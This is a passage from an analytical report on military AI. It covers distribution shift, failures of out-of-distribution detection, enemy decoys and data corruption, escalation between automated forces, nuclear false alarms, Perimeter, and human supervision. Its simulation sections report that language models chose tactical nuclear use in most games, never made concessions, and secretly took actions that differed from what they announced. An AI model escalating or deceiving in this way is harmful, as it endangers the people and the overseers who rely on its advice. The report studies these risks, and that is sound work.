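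The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor one will produce long lists. The lists can also help identify unclear cases to refer to an officer. For example, a ship might fire automatically only when "missile" is the only label on the list.

The argument requires the new track and the 99 old ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. A track from a parcel drone that did not exist when the engineers collected the other 99 is not exchangeable with them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this assumption very often fails, and that the lists can then miss the right answer more often than promised.

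Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average, and *CLEAR* (2025) warns that it reveals very little about the overall quality of a method. If 1% of tracks are missiles, the software could leave "missile" off the list every time a missile appeared and still be right about 99% of tracks. In a war where half the tracks were missiles, the same software would be right about only half of them. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on ordinary test images but failed when the researchers resampled them to change the mix of diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the lists leave out the right answer more often when more of the cases come from a group that is hard for the model to classify. The parcel drones would be such a group.

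#### What the pandemic did to one set of forecasts

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured the effect of a real shift, the COVID-19 pandemic, on eight prediction tasks from a company supply-chain dataset. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, used data from February to July 2020 to set cut-offs meant to produce lists that were right 90% of the time, and then tested them on later records. Before the test period, the lists were right between 84% and nearly 100% of the time across the tasks. On the later records, the range was 12% to 100%. The share of lists that were right fell by 77 percentage points on one task and by only 0.1 on another, although all eight went through the same pandemic.

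Statistical tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the size of the measured change was almost unrelated to how much the models' performance fell. The worst-affected models also became more confident as they became less accurate. A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor of the fall in performance. Models that relied on transaction numbers, which are new in every period, failed badly, while those that relied on stable facts such as the product or the organisation did much better.

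The military equivalent of the transaction number would be a radio frequency or unit marking, which can identify an enemy perfectly until the enemy changes it. Engineers can check whether a system depends on such a feature before putting it into use. However, Lee's check worked for one family of models but not for neural networks, which most image-recognition systems use. Two of the eight tasks also looked vulnerable under the check but held up fairly well or completely.

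These results are also a reason for caution about logistics, where the case for automation is otherwise strongest, because performance fell by more than 70 points on three of the eight tasks. A company can correct its forecasts the following month, but a military force may not have that chance.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes a way to adjust the cut-off using new cases whose true labels are unknown. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, this recovered some of the lost accuracy but made the lists longer. On a ship, longer lists mean more referrals, so the officer would have the most work when the situation was new. Where possible, it is better to collect new labelled cases and recalculate the cut-off. A hospital can usually do this within months, but a navy would first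 have to find out what the objects it shot at were.

### Whether software can recognise what it hasn't seen

If software could reliably recognize tracks unlike anything in its records, it could refer them to a person, which would make the problem much smaller. Engineers call this recognition *out-of-distribution detection*. Most methods take a model that sorts objects into known types and look for signs that an object fits none of them, such as low confidence or unusual internal measurements.

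Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data can't work reliably, because the model only learns the differences it needs for its own task. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. In one experiment, they trained a model on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common detection method scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model represented dogs and cats almost identically because its training hadn't required it to tell them apart.

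Low confidence is also an unreliable warning that an input is unfamiliar. A model can be unsure about a familiar tank because the picture is blurred, and very sure about a tractor it has never seen if the picture is clear. Li and colleagues also tried larger models, more training data, groups of models and an extra "unseen" category, and found that none of them solved the problem. They criticise only this way of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and don't claim that people or other kinds of software can't tell a dog from a truck.

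A detector's overall score can make it look better than it is. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares new methods with an established one called Energy, which scores 0.88 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. But when engineers set Energy to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepts about 57% of unfamiliar ones. Newer methods try to improve on Energy, but before buying any of them, a navy should ask what share of unfamiliar images it accepts at a setting like this.

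Fewer objects are new to large models trained on much of the internet, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that their training data still limits them. It also describes a promising way to use language models' general knowledge to help an image classifier reject objects outside its categories. For example, a language model could list objects that a missile detector near a city might encounter, such as parcel drones, balloons and police helicopters. This should work well for widely known objects that the detector was not trained on, but it would probably not help with a decoy that an enemy had built in secret.

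A test for shift must also be selective to be useful, and the tests in Lee's study were not. Wartime conditions always differ at least slightly from the training data, so a detector that flags every difference would be warning the crew constantly, and they would learn to ignore it.

### Enemies who change the problem

Unlike parcel drones or pandemics, an enemy makes the statistics unreliable by deliberately trying to fool the system. Suppose a system misidentifies one track in 10,000, always because of the same unusual flight pattern. In peacetime, that pattern turns up by chance about once in 10,000 tracks, but an enemy who discovers it can fly it every time. The failure rate measured in testing was correct, but only for tracks that nobody had chosen for their difficulty.

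Decoys are the oldest method of deception. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid their tanks and put out dummies for NATO's aircraft to bomb. It is still unclear how many real tanks they lost. NATO initially estimated about 120, then lowered this to 93 in a review after the war. Newsweek reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. Decoys probably don't explain the whole gap, since the pilots often flew high and the Yugoslavs had time to tow wrecks away. The decoys fooled trained pilots and analysts, so Kosovo is evidence that deception works in general, but not that it works especially well on machines.

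An enemy can control how often a fixed rule is wrong by changing the mix of real targets and decoys. Suppose software flags 95% of real tanks and 60% of good decoys. If the enemy exposes 100 tanks and no decoys, every flagged object is a real tank. If it adds 300 decoys, the software flags 95 tanks and 180 decoys, so only 35% of the flagged objects are real. If it then hides 80 of the tanks, the figure drops to about 10%. In all three cases, the software flags the same percentage of tanks and decoys as it did in testing. Whether using decoys is worthwhile for the enemy depends mainly on how the price of a decoy compares with the price of the missile that destroys it.

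Opponents can also learn a rule by watching how a system responds. The captain in the earlier example ordered his ship to engage anything that came close enough and fast enough without identifying itself as friendly. An enemy could send cheap drones at various speeds and note which ones the ship fired at. It could then attack with something slightly slower than those drones, or keep sending drones until the ship ran out of interceptors. It could also try to arrange for a civilian aircraft to meet the conditions, which would require no weapon and would hurt the ship's government most.

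Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that clever adversaries will normally respond to military AI by trying to change the problems it solves well. Some changes would be technical, such as corrupting the data that systems learn from. Others would target the people who supply the judgement, through disinformation, subversion and moral controversy, or by dividing allies. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with more AI to be longer and less decisive, whereas its promoters usually promise shorter, more decisive wars. This is a prediction, but it follows fairly directly from the adversaries' incentives.

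One defence is to update the software often. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that nearly all deployed models stop learning once their makers release them, so an enemy that finds a weakness can exploit it until the next update. Continuous learning would shorten that period, but it would also let the enemy influence what the system learns. An enemy could teach the software, or a human operator, to ignore aircraft on a certain route by sending harmless ones along it every day for a month, and then attack along that route.

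Another defence is to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices, but one who chooses at random will win, lose and draw equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. A ship could vary the speed at which it opens fire. But its own crew and nearby friendly pilots also need to know what the ship will do, and varying the rule makes it harder for them to predict.

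### When two automated forces react to each other

The problem becomes harder when the enemy has automated its decisions too. Suppose two navies each program their ships to answer an attack with equal force, and both navies' sensors overestimate incoming attacks by 20%. Although neither rule is aggressive, each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the attack before it, so after ten replies the attacks are about six times as strong as the first one. If each reply takes a minute, this takes ten minutes, which is too short for either government to hold a meeting. If the navies instead reply with two-thirds of the force they detect, each reply is 0.8 times as strong as the attack before it, and after ten replies the attacks are about a tenth as strong as the first one.

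Either navy can therefore stop the growth alone by making its own replies weak enough to offset the other's. But it has to guess the other side's rule, which is presumably secret, and accept looking weak in the meantime. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical, more extreme case of the same mechanism, in which governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones to look tough, and one violation triggers a response that crosses the next line.

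RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) describes other routes to escalation between the United States and Russia. A government that fears losing at machine speed may attack first. Fighting may move faster than leaders can exchange messages. Attacks on conventional radars and command posts may look like attacks on the nuclear forces that also depend on them. If one side slows its operations to signal that it wants to talk, weapons programmed to exploit every opening may treat the pause as a chance to attack. This last route also involves a distribution shift, because a system trained on battles in which a weakening enemy was usually a beaten one has little basis for recognising a deliberate pause as a signal.

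#### RAND's wargame

The most often cited evidence is a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in December 2020.

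The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and China only watched. China's AI ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't work out why, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American team said it would have considered attacking the Chinese carriers next.

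RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also thought that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side used the first arrangement, which had the drawback of leaving the initiative to China.

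The sequence of moves supports a somewhat different reading. The American and Japanese side, where people made most of the decisions, took the decisive step when it deliberately sank the submarine after several provocations. Uncertainty about how much an unmanned loss counts seems to have misled both sides. China may have considered the cargo ship and the aircraft safe targets because nobody was on board, while its opponents considered their loss unacceptable. People could make that mistake without automated decisions, although cheap unmanned targets make it easier.

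The game is also weak evidence for how often escalation would happen. It was one scenario, its outcome depended on who was playing, and RAND called the study exploratory and asked for more games. It showed that a chain of events is plausible enough for experts to play out, but it can't give a probability, for the same reason that one battle can't.

#### Evidence on the other side

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that claims about AI and escalation mostly rest on scenarios and wargames that were not designed as tests. In 2023, CSIS ran a more controlled game with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, but told only one group how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups' choices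 did not differ significantly. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military options alone.

This experiment was better than RAND's because it assigned players randomly, but its question was narrower. It tested whether information about a rival's AI changes how experienced people respond, using a rival whose moves the organisers had scripted. It didn't test how two automated forces react to each other. With only 29 players, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

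CSIS adds that wars are rare, so a model trained on the historical record would rarely predict one. A warning system using such a model would seldom raise an alarm, unless its engineers trained it on a balanced set of wars and non-wars. But a model that nearly always predicts peace isn't much use for recognising an attack, so its buyers would probably make it more sensitive.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and others in which five language models played leaders of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated early in the simulations. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and although most of the models took some violent or nuclear actions, these were rare.

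*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises and scored their actions on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. The median peak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 in games with no fixed end and 900 in games with a deadline. Anthropic's Claude peaked at around 850 in both. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 in two games, both times because the simulation randomly added an accident to an already extreme choice. The models generally threatened nuclear use much more often than they carried it out.

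The models played these games in text and may have treated them as fiction, so the scores are poor predictions of what a military system would do. The difference between 175 and 900 is more informative. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended game could have concluded that it was restrained, and would have been wrong once the game had a deadline, as real crises usually do.

Nobody yet has good evidence of how often automated forces would escalate. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons in a proxy war might hit a great power's forces by mistake, but it rates an overall increase in the risk of great-power war as only "somewhat likely". It notes that leaders managed many Cold War crises successfully and that AI might also help manage crises. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the danger may change as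 armed forces gain experience with the systems. The Cold War comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the leaders in those crises usually had hours to decide. Armed forces can preserve some of that time by limiting how many times a system may respond before a person must approve the next response. Against incoming missiles, the limit should apply only to retaliation, so that a ship can keep shooting missiles down.

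### Whether people cope better with new situations

New situations defeat people too, so these failures don't show that people should make the decisions. Pilots bombed the dummies in Kosovo. The crew of the Vincennes believed that a climbing airliner was diving at them, even though they had a correct altitude reading in front of them. An officer whose experience comes from one war can be as slow to adjust to the next as any model.

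People do seem to have some advantages. They know many things that nobody entered into the software, which is the point of Meehl's broken-leg exception. They can also notice that a situation makes no sense, and then ask a question, wait or send someone to look. Officers have occasionally disbelieved false alarms and been right, most famously in nuclear warning centres, but a few remembered successes don't establish how often people get this right, because nobody keeps a similar list of officers who sensed that something was odd and were wrong.

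A fair comparison would give officers and software the same unfamiliar cases, information and time limit. The organisers would have to mix these cases with ordinary ones without announcing them, because officers who expect surprises will look for them. They would score each side by the losses its mistakes would cause as well as by their number. They would also need to record how often each side referred a case or held fire, since an officer can avoid every false shot by never firing.

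The choice between software and officers in a new situation should depend on how accurate each is there, rather than on how far their accuracy has dropped. Suppose software gets 99% of familiar cases right, officers get 95%, and all mistakes are equally serious. If the software falls to 80% on new cases and the officers fall to 88%, the officers should take over when the situation is new. If the software falls only to 90%, it is still more accurate than the officers, even though it loses nine points and they lose seven. Their smaller drop could mean that people adapt better, but it would be a bad reason to put them in charge.

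The comparison should also measure whether mistakes happen together. Suppose an army has 100 batteries, and each has a 1% chance of misidentifying a new type of aircraft. If officers make the decisions and their errors are independent, about one battery will make the mistake. If all 100 batteries run the same software on similar data, there might be a 99% chance that none makes it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is still one mistake, but 100 simultaneous mistakes could destroy a whole squadron, and an enemy has much more reason to search for an error that every battery shares. Officers with the same training and the same bad intelligence also make mistakes together, so the army would have to measure this for both officers and software.

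Finally, a team playing the enemy should get several weeks to learn the software's rules and just as long to learn the officers' habits before trying to fool either, because an opponent can learn to predict people too.

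## Nuclear warning and launch decisions

No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at a nuclear-armed rival, so neither human judgement nor automated warning has been tested on a real attack. Engineers can count a warning satellite's false alarms, but they have no record of real attacks from which to estimate how likely one is. Nearly eighty years without an attack is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any annual probability up to almost 4%, including one in a million. The probability has presumably also varied a great deal, and was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in an ordinary week.

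Leaders also have very little time to decide whether to launch. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between American and Russian silos, and one launched from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Officers need some of those minutes to confirm the warning, reach the country's leader and transmit orders, which may leave the leader less than ten minutes.

The rule for action thresholds is helpful even when both possible mistakes are terrible. W is the loss from launching when there is no attack, which means starting a nuclear war by accident. M is only the extra loss from not launching when the attack is real, because the incoming warheads will land whatever the leader does. A country with submarines at sea can still retaliate afterwards, so by waiting it mainly loses the missiles in its silos. If starting a war by mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as retaliating with fewer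 missiles, the leader should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above 99.9%.

A country that keeps all its weapons in a few known places might lose its entire ability to retaliate if it waits, so its leader might launch at a much lower probability that an attack is real. Moving weapons to places where they would survive an attack may therefore prevent more mistaken launches than improving the warning software would.

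### Warning, advice and authority

Governments can automate three parts of a nuclear decision: warning, advice and authority. Warning means detecting an attack, with satellites that sense the heat of rocket motors and radars that track what the rockets release. Advice means listing the options and predicting how the other side would respond to each. Authority is the power to order a launch. A government can reserve that power for a person while machines supply everything that person knows about the attack.

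*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's report to the United Nations, includes a proposal from the political scientist Benjamin Zala to limit what armed forces use AI-assisted warnings for. He would give priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres. This is sensible because an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre mostly wastes fuel, so the probability threshold for one can be much lower than for a launch. Zala also wants governments to assess the risks of AI in the warning systems of their non-nuclear allies, because a false alarm can originate in those systems.

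### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and within about six minutes they concluded that there was no attack. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, although the president was not on board. The false warning occurred because data from an exercise had got into the live warning computer.

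On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But command posts were seeing different numbers of missiles, and the warning sensors had detected none. A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

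On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single warhead exploding high above Russia could have blinded the country's radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Operators kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was heading away from Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crew. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to launching its own missiles.

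Separate sources of evidence protected the United States against false warnings of attack in 1979 and 1980. If satellites falsely report an attack on one night in 1,000, and radars independently do the same, both will be wrong on the same night about once in a million nights. This protection disappears if both feed a single computer and officers look only at that computer's output. In both years, the American sensors were working properly, and the errors arose after the data had left them.

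### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Oko reported, with its highest confidence rating, that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

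In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons. His training had taught him an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five missiles made little sense. He was an engineer and knew the Soviet Union had rushed Oko into service with faults. Operators watching the satellite images couldn't see a rocket, although the light was poor. Ground radars showed nothing either, but missiles from America would have taken several more minutes to rise above their horizon, so this became good evidence only after he had made his report. He also said the odds had felt fifty-fifty and he hadn't wanted to be the one who started a war.

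The small number of missiles reported was probably Petrov's best evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 100,000, and that Oko raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if Oko detected every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would be only about 1%. If one attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would report so few, that chance falls to about 0.04%.

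Oko had counted the missiles, so its programmers could have written a rule that flagged small numbers as possible false alarms. Petrov's contribution was knowing why the number mattered. The small number was weaker evidence than the broken leg in Meehl's example, because five missiles made an attack unlikely but didn't rule it out. If a rule dismissed small attacks, an enemy who learned of it could also begin a war with one.

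Petrov's success shows that a person can use relevant knowledge that a warning system lacks. But a single correct decision can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that officers would be wrong as much as 95% of the time. The United States and Russia launched nothing after the five alarms in these incidents, counting the two in June 1980 separately. Even if all five were comparable, five alarms without a launch can't rule out, at the same confidence level, a launch probability of up to 45% per alarm.

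All five alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time. These cases therefore can't show whether people would recognise a real attack.

Petrov had no authority to launch, and his superiors could have waited for the radars, so the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But if he had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had to decide how to respond to a warning that an experienced officer had endorsed. They were already very suspicious of the United States, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

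### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. Its system, Perimeter, became operational in 1985, and Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked on it, especially Colonel Valery Yarynich, so the details are uncertain. By their account, it worked like this:

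1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system, which was otherwise dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military's General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
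5. If those officers decided to retaliate, they launched command rockets, which flew across the country and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter's designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. The officers therefore remained part of the launch decision, although they would have known little beyond the information the system provided. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

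The usual argument for automatic retaliation is that it removes the main reason to attack first, since killing the other side's leaders would not stop their missiles from launching. *AI Arms and Influence* cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. That research measured how people perceive such threats, so it does not show what a leader planning an attack would do.

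Yarynich argued more convincingly that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they die can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Perimeter lowers M, so they need a higher probability of attack before launching. The version with officers in the bunker has the same benefit, as does a fleet of submarines whose crews can retaliate after an attack.

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, and one objection is that a secret system can't deter anyone. This doesn't affect Yarynich's argument, because the Soviet leaders knew about the system. A more serious objection is that a fully automatic system could mistake an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure for an attack. Retaliation also protects nobody once deterrence has failed, so a leader might want the enemy to believe the threat but not want anyone to carry it out. Automation makes it harder to threaten retaliation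 and then hold back.

Suppose automatic retaliation halves the annual chance of a deliberate attack, from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, but adds an annual chance of two in 10,000 of launching by mistake. The total annual chance of nuclear war then rises from two in 10,000 to three in 10,000. Nobody can measure either effect this precisely, and with so little evidence it is hard to justify removing the officers who decide whether to launch.

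### Language models in simulated crises

Hardly anyone proposes that language models should launch nuclear weapons, but the models may well provide advice. Researchers have tested language models' choices in imaginary crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and others, 2024), copies of a single model controlled eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days in each simulation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest.

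In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

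Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, however badly it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. In one game, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn. Some of the study's footnotes say GPT-5.2 did too, which contradicts the main text.

The games' design probably made escalation more likely. The games had winners, and some scenarios included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, which Claude repeated as a reason to act. Random accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, could replace a player's choice only with a more aggressive one. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

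His results on prediction are more relevant to a warning system. In one game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2's move that turn ended in all-out war. The models based their forecasts on an opponent's past restraint, and the forecasts became much worse when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour.

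Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, published a larger and simpler test in August 2026. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% of the time (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM). Both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, 1.9% of the time, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

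All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, far from the consistency of Meehl's formulas. The researchers reordered the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so engineers could probably improve this figure. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether this pattern reflects good strategy or a stereotype.

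Part of the gap between nuclear use in 95% of games and a rate of 1.9% or less per answer comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn, or about 31 choices a game. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. A model that seems safe on single questions may therefore be unsafe over a whole crisis.

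These experiments are still far from a real command system. A model playing a national leader has the authority to launch, whereas a model advising a real leader would be one of several sources of advice, and people would have to transmit and carry out any order. Jensen and colleagues asked models for recommendations, which is closer to real use, but no leader had to act on them. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and measure whether the advice changed what they did.

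### Machine estimates in decisions to go to war

Leaders could also ask a machine whether to start fighting. The just war tradition, which considers when war is morally acceptable, holds that a government shouldn't begin a war with little prospect of success. Some recent writers add that it shouldn't use limited force that is likely to escalate. Both principles seem to require estimating probabilities, but Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that machines are mostly a bad way to do this.

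He acknowledges that people have a dismal record in making decisions about war. Governments have regularly overestimated their chances of victory, and have sometimes fought out of revenge or fear. Experts misjudge wars too. In early 2022, many in Russia and the West expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. Software would not act out of revenge, and it might detect patterns that ministers miss.

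A model that predicts success in war needs past wars labelled as successes or failures, and those labels depend on what each government was trying to achieve. For Ukraine, success could mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or retaking Crimea as well. The definition chosen may change which past wars are comparable. Morale and luck can also decide the result, and both are hard to measure.

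Renic's best example is NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. NATO was almost certain to win militarily, so a good model would have correctly predicted military success, but the country then fell apart. The problem is mainly the choice of question, and people can choose the wrong one without a computer. Ministers could reduce the danger by writing down what they would count as success before they see any estimate. For Libya, they might have asked how likely the country was to have a working government five years later. There are so few comparable cases that any honest estimate would have been very uncertain, but that uncertainty would have been useful to know.

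Renic's deeper worry is that governments will use a percentage instead of arguing about what a war is for. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from past wars, and nobody has compared governments that use such estimates with governments that don't.

Estimates of escalation risk should cover a whole campaign as well as the next strike. If each limited strike has an independent 10% chance of starting a full war, ten strikes have about a 65% chance of starting one.

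Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, writing in Erskine, are more hopeful. They argue that AI could help leaders notice when an adversary is acting out of fear, including fear of something the leaders themselves have done. Their evidence comes from thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban missile crisis, so it shows only that the idea is reasonable. But this kind of advice doesn't depend on a reliable probability. If software suggests that a rival may be moving troops because it expects an attack, a leader can telephone the rival and ask. Wheeler and Holmes also warn against letting data replace personal diplomacy.

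In the same report, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. If so, a government whose software attacks by mistake could find it harder to stop the fighting than one whose officer made the same mistake. She concludes that states should hesitate to deploy systems that aren't more accurate than people.

### Commitments on human control

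On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and didn't define human control or provide any way to check it. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind.

These commitments concern authority to launch, so a government could honour them while letting software determine which warnings and options its leader saw. Even Perimeter might be consistent with them, since officers in the bunker would make the final decision.

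The US Congress has also enacted a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards. The policy preserves the requirement for "positive human actions" when a president decides to use nuclear weapons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The president must therefore authorise any use, rather than only supervise a system that can launch on its own.

Some US legislators want an explicit ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) proposed to deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a broader prohibition in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would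 ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

The prohibition had not become law by 17 November 2026. A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Staff from both chambers began working on a compromise in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) considered a vote unlikely before December but expected a defence bill to pass eventually. The main obstacles were the size of the defence budget and military action against Iran, so the launch prohibition could fail or be delayed for reasons unrelated to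 nuclear weapons.

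## What a human supervisor adds and how supervision fails

Governments that promise to keep a person in control of nuclear weapons assume that the person would sometimes refuse when the machine was wrong. Every targeting system that needs an officer's approval depends on the same assumption, and researchers have begun to test it for conventional weapons.

A supervisor improves decisions only by rejecting bad recommendations at a higher rate than sound ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are mistakes. An officer who rejects 60 of the mistakes and 45 of the sound recommendations leaves 40 mistakes among 895 strikes, so the share of mistakes falls from 10% to about 4.5%. Another officer, who rejects one recommendation in ten at random, stops about 10 mistakes and 90 sound strikes, so the share of mistakes stays at about 10%. The two officers reject almost the same number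 of recommendations, so an army can't judge its supervisors by counting rejections.

### What a supervisor needs

To tell good recommendations from bad ones, an officer needs four things, and can give formal approval without any of them:

- Information the machine lacks, such as the captain's radio message about a friendly jet. An officer who sees only the software's summary of a target can check whether the summary is consistent, but not whether it is true.
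- Time to use that information. Ten seconds is enough to click "approve" but not to telephone the analyst who last studied the site.
- Skill at the task. An officer who can't read a radar picture has no basis for disagreeing with software that can.
- Power to refuse. If superiors demand a written reason for every refusal and none for an approval, officers will refuse less often, whatever the rules allow.

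Long use of the software may weaken some of what a human supervisor adds. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a fear of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave hard choices to software gradually lose the ability to make them. They also describe "moral buffering", in which a person who follows a machine's advice can share the blame for a bad outcome with the machine. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has no such protection. Both worries are plausible, but experiments so far have mostly tested something simpler.

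### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

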